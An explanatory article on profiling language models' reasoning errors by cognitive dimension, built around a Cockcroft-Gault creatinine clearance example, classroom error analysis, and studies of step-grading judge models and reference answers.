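# Profiling Reasoning Failures in Language Models by Cognitive Dimension

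## Why a single score is not enough, and what a profile adds

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Researchers usually judge how well it reasons with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions, called items, with known answers. On most items in mathematics, science or medicine, the model writes out a worked solution, called the trace, before or along with its answer. The usual scoring method ignores the trace and compares only the last number or the chosen option with the answer key. The share of items on which the two match is the model's final-answer accuracy.

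Final-answer accuracy is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it is a poor guide to what went wrong. A profile replaces the single score with one for each dimension, or component of solving a problem, such as recalling a fact, choosing a formula or handling units. Because a benchmark can yield thousands of traces, a second language model, called a judge model, often does the scoring. It receives each trace with instructions on what to check and, usually, a reference solution.

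### One problem, three answers

Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys filter out of the blood. Creatinine clearance is the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys clear of it each minute, and doctors often estimate it from a blood test with the Cockcroft-Gault formula of 1976. The estimate has consequences: a medical dictionary entry, Unbound Medicine's *Cockcroft-Gault formula*, gives its use as adjusting the doses of drugs that leave the body through the kidneys. The formula is

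clearance in mL/min = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for women.

Now take an item. A woman of 60 weighs 70 kg, and her blood creatinine is 134 micromoles per litre (µmol/L). What is her creatinine clearance? The formula requires milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), so the first job is to divide by 88.4:

134 / 88.4 = 1.52 mg/dL

(140 − 60) × 70 / (72 × 1.52) × 0.85 = about 43.6 mL/min

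(The 43.6 comes from using the unrounded creatinine value.) Suppose one trace skips the conversion and puts 134 straight into the formula, giving about 0.49, while another converts correctly but omits the factor for women, giving about 51.3.

Both answers are wrong, so they count the same toward final-answer accuracy. The first is too small by a factor of 88.4, and any clinician would notice that 0.49 is wrong, since a healthy adult clears roughly 100 mL a minute. The second is about 18% too high but looks ordinary, so it is more likely to lead to too large a dose. An otherwise competent model that always skipped the conversion would fail only on blood tests reported in µmol/L, while one that always forgot the factor would fail only on women. Both models could score 50% on a benchmark where half the questions use µmol/L and half are about women.

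Different errors also need different remedies, and *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, on 940 medical calculations and used a judge model to label the errors. Unaided, the model made 757 formula errors and 426 arithmetic errors. When a search tool supplied the right formula, formula errors fell to 211, while arithmetic errors fell only to 318. When the model instead wrote its calculation as code for a machine to execute, arithmetic errors fell to 91, while formula errors stayed about the same, at 776. The judge model may have mislabelled some errors, and the model tested was weak, but a contrast this large is unlikely to be labelling noise. Someone who knew only that the model was often wrong would have had no reason to choose one remedy over the other.

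A single score can also miss an error entirely. The benchmark that Wang and colleagues started from accepts any answer within 5% of the correct one. One of its items asks for a patient's blood sodium, corrected for very high blood sugar. The right calculation is 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100), or 137.2. A model used the wrong coefficient and left out the subtraction, calculating 127 + 0.016 × 527, or 135.4, and the benchmark marked it correct. The 5% tolerance applies to the whole figure, so it allows an error of about 6.9, while the correction that the formula is meant to supply is only 10.2. Either mistake alone would also have passed.

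Two models can also earn nearly the same score with quite different abilities. *SMART* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on mathematics problems and on separate tasks built from the same problems. Two open models from late 2024, Microsoft's Phi-4 14B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, reached 89.6% and 89.0% final-answer accuracy. When asked to restate the problems in a formal language that a solver program could execute, Phi-4 succeeded on 64% and Llama on 49%. On a task that required finding and repairing errors planted in a worked solution, Phi-4 succeeded on 22% and Llama on 40%. The formal-language task partly measures familiarity with an unusual notation, so the first gap may be weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems. The second gap would still matter to anyone choosing between the two models for checking homework, and it is not visible in the overall score.

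### Where the idea of stages comes from

Teachers had this difficulty with pupils long before language models existed. In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Pólya advised students to work in four phases: understand the problem, devise a plan, carry out the plan, and look back. In the creatinine item, understanding the problem includes noticing that the blood test is in µmol/L. The plan is to convert the units and use the formula, carrying it out is arithmetic, and looking back is when 0.49 should seem absurd. Pólya gave no way to score the phases and did not consider the boundaries between them rigid.

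In the mid-1970s, M. Anne Newman, an Australian language educator, developed a diagnostic procedure based on the stages of solving a written problem. In her account, a pupil has to read the words, comprehend what they ask, transform the question into mathematics, carry out the mathematics (which she called process skills) and write down the answer (encoding). After the test, an interviewer goes back over the question with the pupil, making one request for each stage. Ellerton and Clements (1992) reproduce the requests: read me the question, tell me what it asks you to do, tell me a method, show me how you worked it out, write down your answer. The first stage at which the pupil fails determines the error's category. A further category, "careless", covers errors with no known cause.

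Nerida Ellerton and Ken Clements later used the procedure on 206 pupils in their seventh year of school, 145 in Malaysia and 61 in Australia, who had answered the same 24 questions in their own languages. *Newman Error Analysis* (Ellerton and Clements, 1996) reports nearly 2,000 errors. Process skills accounted for only 3% of the Malaysian errors and 14% of the Australian ones, while transformation accounted for 46% and 44%. Most of these pupils could do the sums but could not work out which sums to do. Ellerton and Clements therefore thought that many of the remedial programmes in schools, which had been drilling the standard algorithms, were misdirected.

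Total scores also hid a difference between the two countries. The Australian pupils answered more questions correctly on average, 15.9 against 13.8 for the Malaysians. But when simply asked to calculate 940 − 586, 33% of the Australians got it wrong, compared with 13% of the Malaysians.

A language model's error profile depends on the test items as well as the model. In the same study, Ellerton and Clements found, as others had, that both pupils and questions differ in their "error profiles". One item described a room with 20 children, four more girls than boys, and asked for the number of boys. Among the Australians, 86% of the errors on it were failures of transformation and none were failures of process skills. On the subtraction item, the same pupils made no transformation errors, and 35% of their errors were failures of process skills. Similarly, a model that is bad at handling units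 will show no unit errors if the items give creatinine only in mg/dL.

Physics has its own research on problem solving. Larkin and Reif (1979), in *Understanding and Teaching Problem-Solving in Physics*, observed individuals in detail to model how they solve mechanics problems, with the aim of informing teaching. Studies of this kind, by Larkin and others, compared physicists with beginners. Docktor and Heller (2009), in *Robust Assessment Instrument for Student Problem Solving*, report that the main difference is that experts first make a rough, qualitative assessment of the situation and consider which principles might apply, while novices tend to go straight to writing equations. The studies were limited because they mostly used textbook problems from a few topics, which were hardly problems at all for the physicists.

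Docktor and Heller turned this research into a marking scheme for written solutions that closely resembles a profile of a language model. A grader gives up to five points each for a useful description of the problem, the choice of physical principles, their application to the case, the mathematics, and the logical progression of the whole solution. The scheme does not score planning and checking separately, partly because students seldom write them down. Graders are to mark what is written and not assume that missing reasoning was sound. Likewise, a judge model can mark only the steps that appear in a trace.

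It is less settled whether the stages come in a fixed order, as Newman assumed. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025), which tested language models on competition physics, draws on four phases much like Pólya's: represent the problem, select a strategy, execute it, and evaluate the result. It treats the first two as the most important for success, but notes that solvers may take the phases in varying order and return to them several times. This affects marking because, in a trace that doubles back, the model may later correct an early wrong step.

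### Four ways to build a profile, and two questions about the result

Researchers profile language models in four ways, and the creatinine item could be used in any of them. They can grade the steps of a trace, as Wang and colleagues do, with separate marks for the formula, the values taken from the question and the arithmetic. They can give each dimension its own task, as Hou and colleagues do, which here might mean asking only for 134 µmol/L in mg/dL. They can remove or change one demand, for example by stating the creatinine in mg/dL from the start, or by varying a problem's numbers and wording, as *SymPyBench* (Imani, Moon and colleagues, 2026) does with university physics. Or they can infer skills statistically from the right and wrong answers to many items, only some of which require a unit conversion.

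Before acting on any profile, it is worth checking whether a second rater would put the same failure in the same category. The skipped conversion shows how easily raters could differ. Wang and colleagues sort wrong solutions into named categories. They list treating µmol/L as mg/dL under "incorrect variable extraction" and using 134 µmol/L as 134 mg/dL under "unit conversion error", although these are the same mistake. The forgotten factor for women has its own category, but it also fits the definition of a formula error, which covers omitted coefficients. Letting raters tick more than one category helps a little, though two raters can then tick different sets. Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

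The other question is whether the dimensions are separate or whether several scores measure the same thing. In the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, supplying the formula cut formula errors, as expected, but it also cut unit conversion errors from 204 to 107 and missing or misused adjustment factors from 148 to 44. Perhaps knowing a formula includes knowing its units and its adjustment factor for women, in which case errors in all three categories partly reflected one gap in knowledge. Or perhaps converting units is a separate skill, and the text that came with the formula prompted the model to use it. Error counts alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

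## The dimensions: recall, formula choice, units, derivation and the lines between them

A skipped conversion can count as a failure to handle units or as a failure to know the formula, and published schemes draw the line between the two in different places. Seven dimensions still appear across these schemes, under various names. For each dimension, the table gives a test that a grader could apply to a trace and an example of a failure on the creatinine item (a woman of 60, weight 70 kg, creatinine 134 µmol/L).

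| Dimension | Success | A failure on the creatinine item |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The facts, formulas and constants in the trace are correct, including the units that go with them | The model writes 150 − age instead of 140 − age |
| Formula choice | The formula gives the quantity asked for and is valid for this case | The model uses a correct formula for a different measure of kidney function |
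| Extraction | Every value needed comes from the question with the right number, unit and date | The model takes the creatinine from an earlier blood test |
| Unit handling | Each value enters the formula in the unit that the formula requires, and the answer has the right unit | The model puts 134 where the formula requires mg/dL |
| Multi-step derivation | Each step follows from earlier ones, and no step or result goes missing | The model writes the factor 0.85 in the formula, then leaves it out of the calculation |
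| Arithmetic | The operations on numbers, as written, give the right results | The model writes 80 × 70 = 5,400 |
| Checking | The model finds and repairs its wrong steps, and leaves the right ones alone | The model reports 0.49 mL/min without comment |

The creatinine item requires little multi-step derivation because it needs only one formula. Derivation matters more in physics. Suppose a block of mass m slides from rest down a frictionless ramp of height h and runs into a spring of stiffness k. To find how far the spring compresses, the solver sets the energy lost, mgh, equal to the energy stored, ½kx², and rearranges to get x = √(2mgh/k). A model that recalled both energies correctly but ended with x = 2mgh/k would have failed at derivation, which includes rearranging symbols, rather than at arithmetic, which covers only numbers.

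A test of checking needs to count both the errors a model corrects and the right answers it abandons, because reflection can cause either. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), Cui, Jiang and colleagues asked models to reflect on their answers and revise them if necessary. On a set of English rule-following items, the accuracy of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, with thinking mode on, fell from 40% to 13% after reflection, while that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rose from 17% to 25%.

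### Stage, ability, error type and demand

Published schemes use "dimension", or a similar term, for four different things, and unit conversion can be any of them.

A stage is a part of the solution, whether or not the model gets it right, such as the line of a trace where the model converts 134 µmol/L to 1.52 mg/dL. An ability is something the model can do across many items, such as converting units reliably. One trace can't show whether a model has an ability, since a model that converts correctly 95 times in 100 will still make occasional mistakes. An error type describes something wrong with a particular solution. A demand is a property of the item, fixed before any model attempts it. For example, an item that gives creatinine in µmol/L requires a conversion because the standard formula uses mg/dL.

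A model can fail an item that demands a unit conversion because it did not recall the factor for women, and that failure is not evidence about how it handles units. It can also make a unit error on an item that demands no conversion. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a study of how models learn arithmetic, lists a case in which a model calculated an intermediate result of 42 pills per week and then misinterpreted the unit.

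*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) varies the demands of algebra problems along nine "complexity dimensions", such as how deeply the expressions are nested and how long the chain of steps is. It settles on a core of five, partly because some of the nine overlapped. One of them mostly reflected nesting and chain length combined. A low score on long chains shows that they are hard for the model, but not whether the model loses track of results, makes more slips because there are more steps, or fails for some other reason.

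In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) divide a reasoning trace into stages and label each by the operation it performs. The labels ignore correctness, so a wrong sum still counts as "arithmetic computation". The team also trained a simple classifier to recognise the operation from the internal activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It scored 0.955 on steps with factual errors and 0.971 on similar steps without them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that a step's function and its correctness are partly separate inside the model too. But Jeong and colleagues treat their labels as descriptions of text, not of cognitive states. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) goes further and argues that models solve word problems through an internal pipeline of four stages.

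The riskiest step is inferring a missing ability from a type of error. *SCIBENCH* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) did this with a benchmark of college textbook problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics. Two students reviewed wrong solutions by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and noted the line where each went wrong and why. The team used 112 of these notes to identify ten skills that the model might lack: logical decomposition, identifying assumptions, spatial perception, causal reasoning, problem deduction, abstract reasoning, scientific literacy, code conversion, logical reasoning and calculation. A judge model then attributed each wrong answer to one missing skill.

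With this method, the team found that asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step cut the share of errors due to calculation from 29.0% to 13.6%, while the share due to causal reasoning rose from 18.3% to 32.2%. They concluded that a way of prompting can improve one skill and hurt another. That may be true, but each wrong answer had only one label. If a solution had both a flawed argument and a calculation mistake, fixing the calculation could change its label from calculation error to reasoning error, even though the argument was no worse. Many errors could have changed labels this way, because final-answer accuracy rose only from 9.6% to 12.2%.

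### When the conversion is inside the formula

The 72 in the Cockcroft-Gault formula goes with creatinine in mg/dL, which is how the National Kidney Foundation in the United States gives it. British laboratories report µmol/L, and NHS Highland's *Prescribing medicines in renal impairment (Guidelines)* has a version to match. For women it is

clearance in mL/min = (140 − age) × weight in kg × 1.04 / creatinine in µmol/L,

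with 1.23 in place of 1.04 for men. The 1.23 is 88.4 / 72, and the 1.04 is 88.4 × 0.85 / 72, so both the conversion and the factor for women have disappeared into the constant. For the patient above, this gives 80 × 70 × 1.04 / 134, or about 43.5. GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, does half of each: it puts the conversion into the constant 1.23 but multiplies by 0.85 for women as a separate step, which gives 43.7.

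In the trace that ended with 0.49, the model calculated 80 × 70 × 0.85 / (72 × 134). If it was using the mg/dL formula, it recalled the formula correctly but failed to convert the units, which is a unit error. If it was using a formula for µmol/L, no conversion was needed, and it made a recall error by using a constant of 0.85 / 72, or about 0.012, instead of 1.04. The calculation and answer are the same in both cases, so a grader can tell the errors apart only if the model wrote down which unit its formula takes.

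A third possibility is that the model miscopied the value from the question as "134 mg/dL". That would be an extraction error, and it would explain why the model did not convert the units. A unit written in the trace would also settle which of the two overlapping categories applies in the study of medical calculations by Wang and colleagues. If the trace has no units, labelling the error "undetermined" is more honest than guessing.

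The opposite mistake is also possible. A model that recalled the 1.04 version and then converted the creatinine to 1.52 mg/dL would get about 3,842 mL/min, even though the conversion was correct. So unit handling has to include checking that the value is in the units the formula requires, not only performing conversions.

A grading scheme can easily miss units. Besides their error types, Wang and colleagues grade four stages: formula, extracted values, calculation and final answer, with no separate stage for units. Suppose a model writes the mg/dL formula, correctly extracts 134 µmol/L and puts 134 into the formula without converting it. Taken literally, the instructions to the judge model would have it mark the formula and the extracted value correct. It would also mark the calculation correct, because it is told to ignore whether the inputs were appropriate. Only the final answer would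 be marked wrong.

### Misremembered, misapplied or misread

A model can use the wrong formula because it misremembers the right one or because it correctly remembers one that does not suit the case. People also make the second mistake. *Prescribing medicines in renal impairment*, a 2019 notice from the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, describes an elderly patient starting an anticoagulant. The prescriber based the dose on eGFR, the kidney function estimate that laboratories routinely report, which is suitable for most drugs and most patients. The patient had a significant bleed. A later review using creatinine clearance, the estimate the regulator advises for these drugs, found that the dose had been too high.

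A sheet of formulas would help someone who had forgotten the 1.04, but not this prescriber, who needed a rule about when to use which formula. Such rules differ between authorities. NHS Highland and the MHRA want Cockcroft-Gault for this group of anticoagulants, whereas the National Kidney Foundation advises against using it for drug dosing at all. An item that tests formula choice therefore has to make clear whose guidance applies. Many items name the formula, which avoids this problem but means they don't test formula choice.

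The two failures can be hard to tell apart in a trace, as with the model that miscalculated a patient's corrected blood sodium. It used a coefficient of 0.016, which comes from an older correction published in 1973, so it may have chosen the wrong formula. But it also didn't subtract 100, which both corrections require, so it recalled the formula incorrectly, whichever one it was using.

Wang and colleagues first gave their human annotators separate categories for a wrong formula and a garbled one, then merged them in the final scheme. With the categories merged, the drop in formula errors in their search tool experiment could reflect better choice, better recall or both, because the tool picked out the relevant formula and also supplied its text.

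When a model misreads an input, the grader also has to decide how to score the steps that follow. Suppose the patient's notes also contain yesterday's creatinine, 98 µmol/L, and the model uses that value by mistake. It converts it correctly to 1.11 mg/dL, applies the right formula and gets 59.6 mL/min. For a profile, it is better to judge each step by the inputs it received, which gives one failure, in extraction. Comparing each line with the reference solution would mark the conversion, calculation and answer wrong, and the profile would then show poor unit handling and poor arithmetic when the model did both correctly.

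Judging steps by their inputs does not settle every case. In another example from *Shattered Compositionality*, a model added nine numbers one at a time. Each addition was correct, but the model added one 48 twice and got 640 instead of 592. By the definitions above, this is a failure of derivation because the model lost track of which numbers it had added, but Wang and colleagues count duplicated terms as arithmetic errors.

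Missing brackets are similarly hard to classify. The Framingham formula, QT + 154 × (1 − RR), adjusts the QT interval (a heart-rhythm measurement) for heart rate, where RR is the time between beats. Under the annotation instructions, leaving out these brackets is a formula error, but writing (A + B) × C as A + B × C is an arithmetic error. One could count the omission as a formula error only if the brackets were already missing when the model wrote down the formula. If the model dropped them while substituting the numbers, it had recalled the formula correctly.

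### Comparing four schemes

The medical scheme has eight error types: formula error, incorrect extraction, clinical misinterpretation, missing variables, failed demographic adjustment (such as omitting the 0.85 factor), unit conversion error, arithmetic error and rounding error. Jeong and colleagues group 28 labels under Pólya's four phases.

Cui and colleagues start from ACT-R, a theory of human cognition in which separate modules work together to produce thought. They derive five capabilities and divide these into 16 operations:

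- goal setting: task identification and goal decomposition
- knowledge retrieval: factual recall and episodic memory
- rule execution: classification, rule execution, logical deduction, causal reasoning and mathematical computation
- association and analogy: association, analogy and inductive reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking: self-checking, rationality evaluation, error correction and working memory update.

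The next table matches the four schemes to the seven dimensions. The matches are approximate, particularly for SciBench, whose skills have broad definitions.

| Dimension | SciBench | Wang and colleagues, error types | Jeong and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Scientific literacy | Formula error | Recall | Factual recall |
| Formula choice | Scientific literacy, identifying assumptions | Formula error | Matching, pattern matching | Task identification, at best |
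| Extraction | None | Incorrect extraction, missing variables | Extraction | None |
| Unit handling | None | Unit conversion error | Dimensional analysis, as a final check | None |
| Derivation | Decomposition, deduction, logical reasoning | None | Decomposition, deduction, algebraic manipulation | Goal decomposition, logical deduction |
| Arithmetic | Calculation | Arithmetic error, rounding error | Arithmetic computation | Mathematical computation |
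| Checking | None | None | Error detection, strategy validation | Self-checking, error correction |

A good scheme should cover the failures that occur, and each of these has gaps. The medical scheme has no category for derivation, which is reasonable when most items need one formula or one scoring rule but would not work for physics. SciBench has no skill for units, and its answer format reflects this. It stores the unit separately and treats a power of ten as part of it, so the stored answer to a problem whose solution is 2.2 × 10⁻³¹ m is 2.2. The seven dimensions have no equivalent of clinical misinterpretation, which covers a model that reads "trace ascites", a little fluid in the abdomen, and scores it as no ascites. The model has extracted the right words and may know the scoring rule, but it has misjudged what the words mean.

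Wider coverage tends to bring more overlap. A flawed argument could fit at least four of the SciBench skills: logical decomposition, problem deduction, abstract reasoning or logical reasoning. Human reviewers discarded about 20% of the judge model's labels as wrong, though the judge was GPT-3.5 and a better model might have done better with the same list. Cui and colleagues describe the capabilities they test as orthogonal, meaning independent, and had four experts check that each item requires only the intended operation. But they score mathematical computation on both the validity of the steps and the final number, which combines derivation with arithmetic. Their checking scores come from the model's reflections on its other answers, so they depend partly on how good those answers were. Experts also cannot tell from reading items whether abilities vary independently, because that is a statistical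 question.

A scheme also has to work with what a grader can observe. Jeong and colleagues meet this requirement by labeling only what is in the text. They also separate recalling a piece of knowledge from deciding whether it applies, which they call "matching". This is the same distinction as the one between recall and formula choice. The matching label is of little use, though, when a model writes down a formula without saying why. *SMART* and *CogMath* (2025) avoid guessing by giving each dimension its own task, but this tests the dimension outside a full solution.

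The strongest reason to separate two categories is that they need different repairs. Formula and arithmetic errors each fell by about 80% when Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B both the search tool and the ability to run code, but extraction errors fell by only 21% and clinical misinterpretations by 27%. Anyone improving that model further would want to know how many of its remaining failures were of the last two types. *PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of Olympiad physics, divides errors only into execution slips and fundamental reasoning errors, which may be enough to decide whether a calculator would help but not whether a formula sheet would.

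The right scheme depends partly on the repair available. Someone who plans to give a model a formula sheet needs to count recall and formula-choice failures separately, because the sheet fixes only recall. Someone with a search tool that reliably finds the right formula for the case can count them together.

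## Locating the first wrong step in a written solution

The most direct way to build a profile is to grade a trace step by step. In the medical calculation study, Wang and colleagues use a judge model to mark each of four steps (formula, extracted values, calculation and final answer) true or false, and a case passes only if all four are true.

Their items come from MedCalc-Bench, a set of 1,048 patient cases built around 55 calculators that doctors use. The team first removed 108 cases with a faulty answer key or accepted range, which left 940. For example, the answer key for one blood clot risk score gave a point to every woman, although the rule gives it only for pregnancy and a few related conditions.

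The judge, a DeepSeek model, compares the formula with a library of reference formulas for the 55 calculators. It then compares the extracted values with a list that comes with the case, and a single mismatch fails the step. It marks the calculation without any reference, so that the right answer cannot bias its marking. For the final answer, a rounding rule replaces the old 5% tolerance, so an answer given to two decimal places must be within 0.005 of the correct one.

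OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 62.7% under the old scoring and 43.6% under the new. The drop includes both answers within the old 5% tolerance that failed the new rounding rule and acceptable answers that the model reached through a faulty step. The rounding rule may have been looser in practice than stated, because the judge is instructed to accept answers rounded to the nearest whole number.

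### Two rates from the same marks

Wang and colleagues calculate two rates for each step:

conditional correctness of a step = P(the step is right, given that all earlier steps are right)

first-error rate of a step = P(all earlier steps are right and this one is wrong, given that the case fails)

Conditional correctness divides by the solutions that reached the step without an error, while the first-error rate divides by all the solutions that failed, so the two can give quite different impressions of the same model. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions. Twenty fail first at the formula, 16 of the remaining 80 at extraction, and 8 of the remaining 64 at arithmetic. The other 56 pass.

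| Step | Reach it without an error | Fail here first | Conditional correctness | First-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 100 | 20 | 80% | 20/44 = 45% |
| Extraction | 80 | 16 | 80% | 16/44 = 36% |
| Arithmetic | 64 | 8 | 87.5% | 8/44 = 18% |

The model is equally reliable at formulas and at extraction, but formula mistakes are counted as the first error more often because that step comes first. This could easily mislead someone choosing what to fix. Suppose a tool made the formula right every time, and the 20 rescued solutions then did as well as the others. Extraction errors would cause 20 of the 100 solutions to fail and arithmetic errors another 10, so 70 would pass. Perfect extraction would also bring the total to 70, so the two repairs would help equally, even though the first-error rates are 45% for formulas and 36% for extraction. With the formula tool in place, extraction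 would account for 20 of the 30 remaining failures, or 67%, even though the model would be no worse at it than before.

So conditional correctness is the better number for a profile, but it grades each later step on a selected sample. If the 20 formula failures came from complicated scores with many inputs, and the model would have extracted the values correctly in only half of them, its extraction accuracy over all 100 cases would be 74%, not 80%. This selection can distort comparisons between models even more. A model that knows only the simple formulas is graded on extraction only in the simple cases, so it may look better at reading patient notes than a stronger model that is also graded on the hard ones.

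Both rates also depend on the judge. Wang and colleagues had three models grade a version of their system that did its calculations in words instead of code. The first-error rate for the calculation step was 31.9% with a DeepSeek model as judge, 17.0% with GPT-4o-mini and 7.0% with GPT-4.1. The choice of judge therefore affects whether arithmetic looks like a major weakness or one that hardly matters.

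### After the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early and widely used test of whether models can find mistakes in mathematical solutions, requires models to find only the earliest mistake. The paper gives the usual reason, which is that it is debatable whether the steps after a mistake count as "correct". For example, if a solution calculates x = 2 when x should be 3, the algebra that follows may obey every rule but still use the wrong number.

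Other papers grade the steps after the first error, but their rules differ. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) follows the practice of mathematics competitions and counts any step that derives from a mistake as wrong. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) also counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error, but counts it as right if it corrects the error or starts a new, sound approach. Under both rules, a correct unit conversion of yesterday's creatinine value is wrong, whereas a grader who checks only whether each step follows from its inputs would mark it right.

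Wang and colleagues are not quite consistent. Their definitions allow a step to be correct only if the previous step was, yet in the corrected sodium example their judge marked the formula wrong and the arithmetic right. This doesn't affect conditional correctness or the first-error rate, since neither uses any mark after the first error, but it would affect a simple count of the marks for each step.

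Stopping at the first error leaves later ones unrecorded, so a trace with both a wrong formula and an arithmetic mistake counts only as a formula failure. It also doesn't show whether the first error affected the final answer, since a second mistake can cancel it. In the creatinine item, for example, a model might misremember 140 − age as 150 − age and also misread the patient's age as 70 instead of 60. The result would still be 80, and the final answer would be right.

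Solutions to hard problems often contain wrong steps even when the final answer is right. Among correct-answer solutions from open models of 2024, Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems, but in 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. Newer models also make these errors. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to very hard physics questions. Of the 154 with a correct answer, 24 contained a genuine error.

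Long traces also contain false starts, and graders have to decide whether these are errors. Yeadon and colleagues sensibly count no error when a model tries an approach, finds that it does not work and drops it, but they do count any false statement made along the way, even if the model later abandons that approach. Before they adopted this rule, false starts were the largest source of disagreement in their annotators' discussions.

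### How well judge models find the first error

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions, from grade-school to olympiad level. For each one, the judge has to give the number of the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. The judge's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on flawed and clean solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores zero. In December 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length, scored 87.9.

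Those scores apply to fairly clear cases. Zheng and colleagues consulted up to five experts per solution, kept it only if three agreed on the step, and discarded about 30% of the solutions. People also find the task hard. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a physics solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on exactly where the first error was.

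Models may have little left to gain on the easier half of ProcessBench. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 solutions from that half, with reference solutions provided. Claude named the exact step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions, came within one step in 94, and recognised 97 of 100 clean ones, for an F1 of about 91. Two years earlier, o1-mini had scored 93.2 and 88.9 on the two sets that the sample came from, without reference solutions. The sample is small, but if a much stronger model does no better, some of the remaining errors may be due to disputable labels.

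Harder material gives very different results. Pandit and colleagues had mathematicians mark 200 solutions, most of them proofs, that three leading 2025 models wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. At finding the first error, GPT-5 scored 69.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 39.3. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained specifically to grade steps, scored 37.3, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench. The weaker judges failed mostly by approving nearly every step.

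Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, returned to the same solutions with a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini. When they pooled eight readings, it caught about 90% of all the wrong steps, not only the first ones, though each extra reading also adds false alarms. They then tested GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written proofs of research-level results, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. The model found 54% of the errors in a single reading, and 66% when it first rewrote each proof as self-contained pieces with their premises spelled out and checked the pieces one at a time. With either method, about a quarter of its objections matched none of the referees'. The percentages are rough because there were only 24 errors, but a judge that misses this many could well miss the first one.

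Medical reasoning seems harder to check than school mathematics. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the same judges on both in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*. DeepSeek-V3.2 located the first error in 81% of flawed grade-school solutions but in 45% of flawed medical traces, and it also reported an error in two thirds of the medical traces that had none. Llama 3.3 70B located the first error in 69% of the flawed grade-school solutions and 12% of the flawed medical traces. The medical errors were artificial, which may account for part of the gap.

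Their explanation is that a wrong clinical judgement can sound plausible until its consequences appear several steps later, so a judge reading forwards identifies the later step as the first error. Their remedy also checks whether each step supports the next, then tries repairing the suspect steps to see which repair removes the inconsistency. This raised Llama's score to 27%, which is still poor. The judge in the medical calculation study probably had an easier task, because formulas and laboratory values are easier to check against a list than a diagnosis is.

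The first mistake is even harder to find in long traces. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out a task through a long series of actions. The agents' programming and computer-use runs averaged around 30 steps and went up to 200. The best of six judge models, a group that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, found the first mistake in 27% of the programming runs and 32% of the computer-use runs. A small model the team trained for this did better than all six, so size and general ability are not the only things that matter. The layout of the trace may matter too. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models locate their own first error more accurately in structured traces than in free-form ones.

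### What a reference answer does to the judge

Most step-grading schemes give the judge a reference, which usually improves its scores. To find out why, Yeadon and colleagues had eight judge models mark physics solutions with and without the correct answer. Seeing the answer raised the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on flawed and on clean solutions) from 0.64 to 0.80. But the gain in catching errors came from solutions with a wrong answer, where the detection rate rose by 30 percentage points. The judges showed no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through a faulty step.

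The team then gave the judges false answers without changing the solutions. When seven of the judges were told that a solution's wrong answer was correct, they reported errors 66 points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. When they were given a false answer alongside a flawless solution, they reported errors 58 points more often, and in 83% of these new false alarms they placed the error at a step inside the argument.

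Wrong answer keys are not rare. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, and found 16 with an incorrect or unphysical reference answer. Removing the 108 cases therefore seems a necessary part of Wang and colleagues' method, and hiding the answer during the calculation check seems wise.

A correct reference can also cause grading errors if it shows only one of several valid methods. The judge in the medical study may accept any variant of a formula that the library lists. If the library has only the mg/dL version of Cockcroft-Gault, a trace that uses the µmol/L version will pass only if the judge recognizes that the two are equivalent. Valid methods can differ much more in physics. A student can find how far the block compresses the spring by using energy conservation or by solving the equation of motion, and the two solutions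 share almost no lines.

### Whether the trace shows how the model got its answer

Even a perfect judge grades only what the model wrote. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes a trace's validity, meaning that its reasoning is correct, from its faithfulness, meaning that it reflects the information the model actually relied on. Step grading measures validity, but a trace must also be faithful to explain why the model failed.

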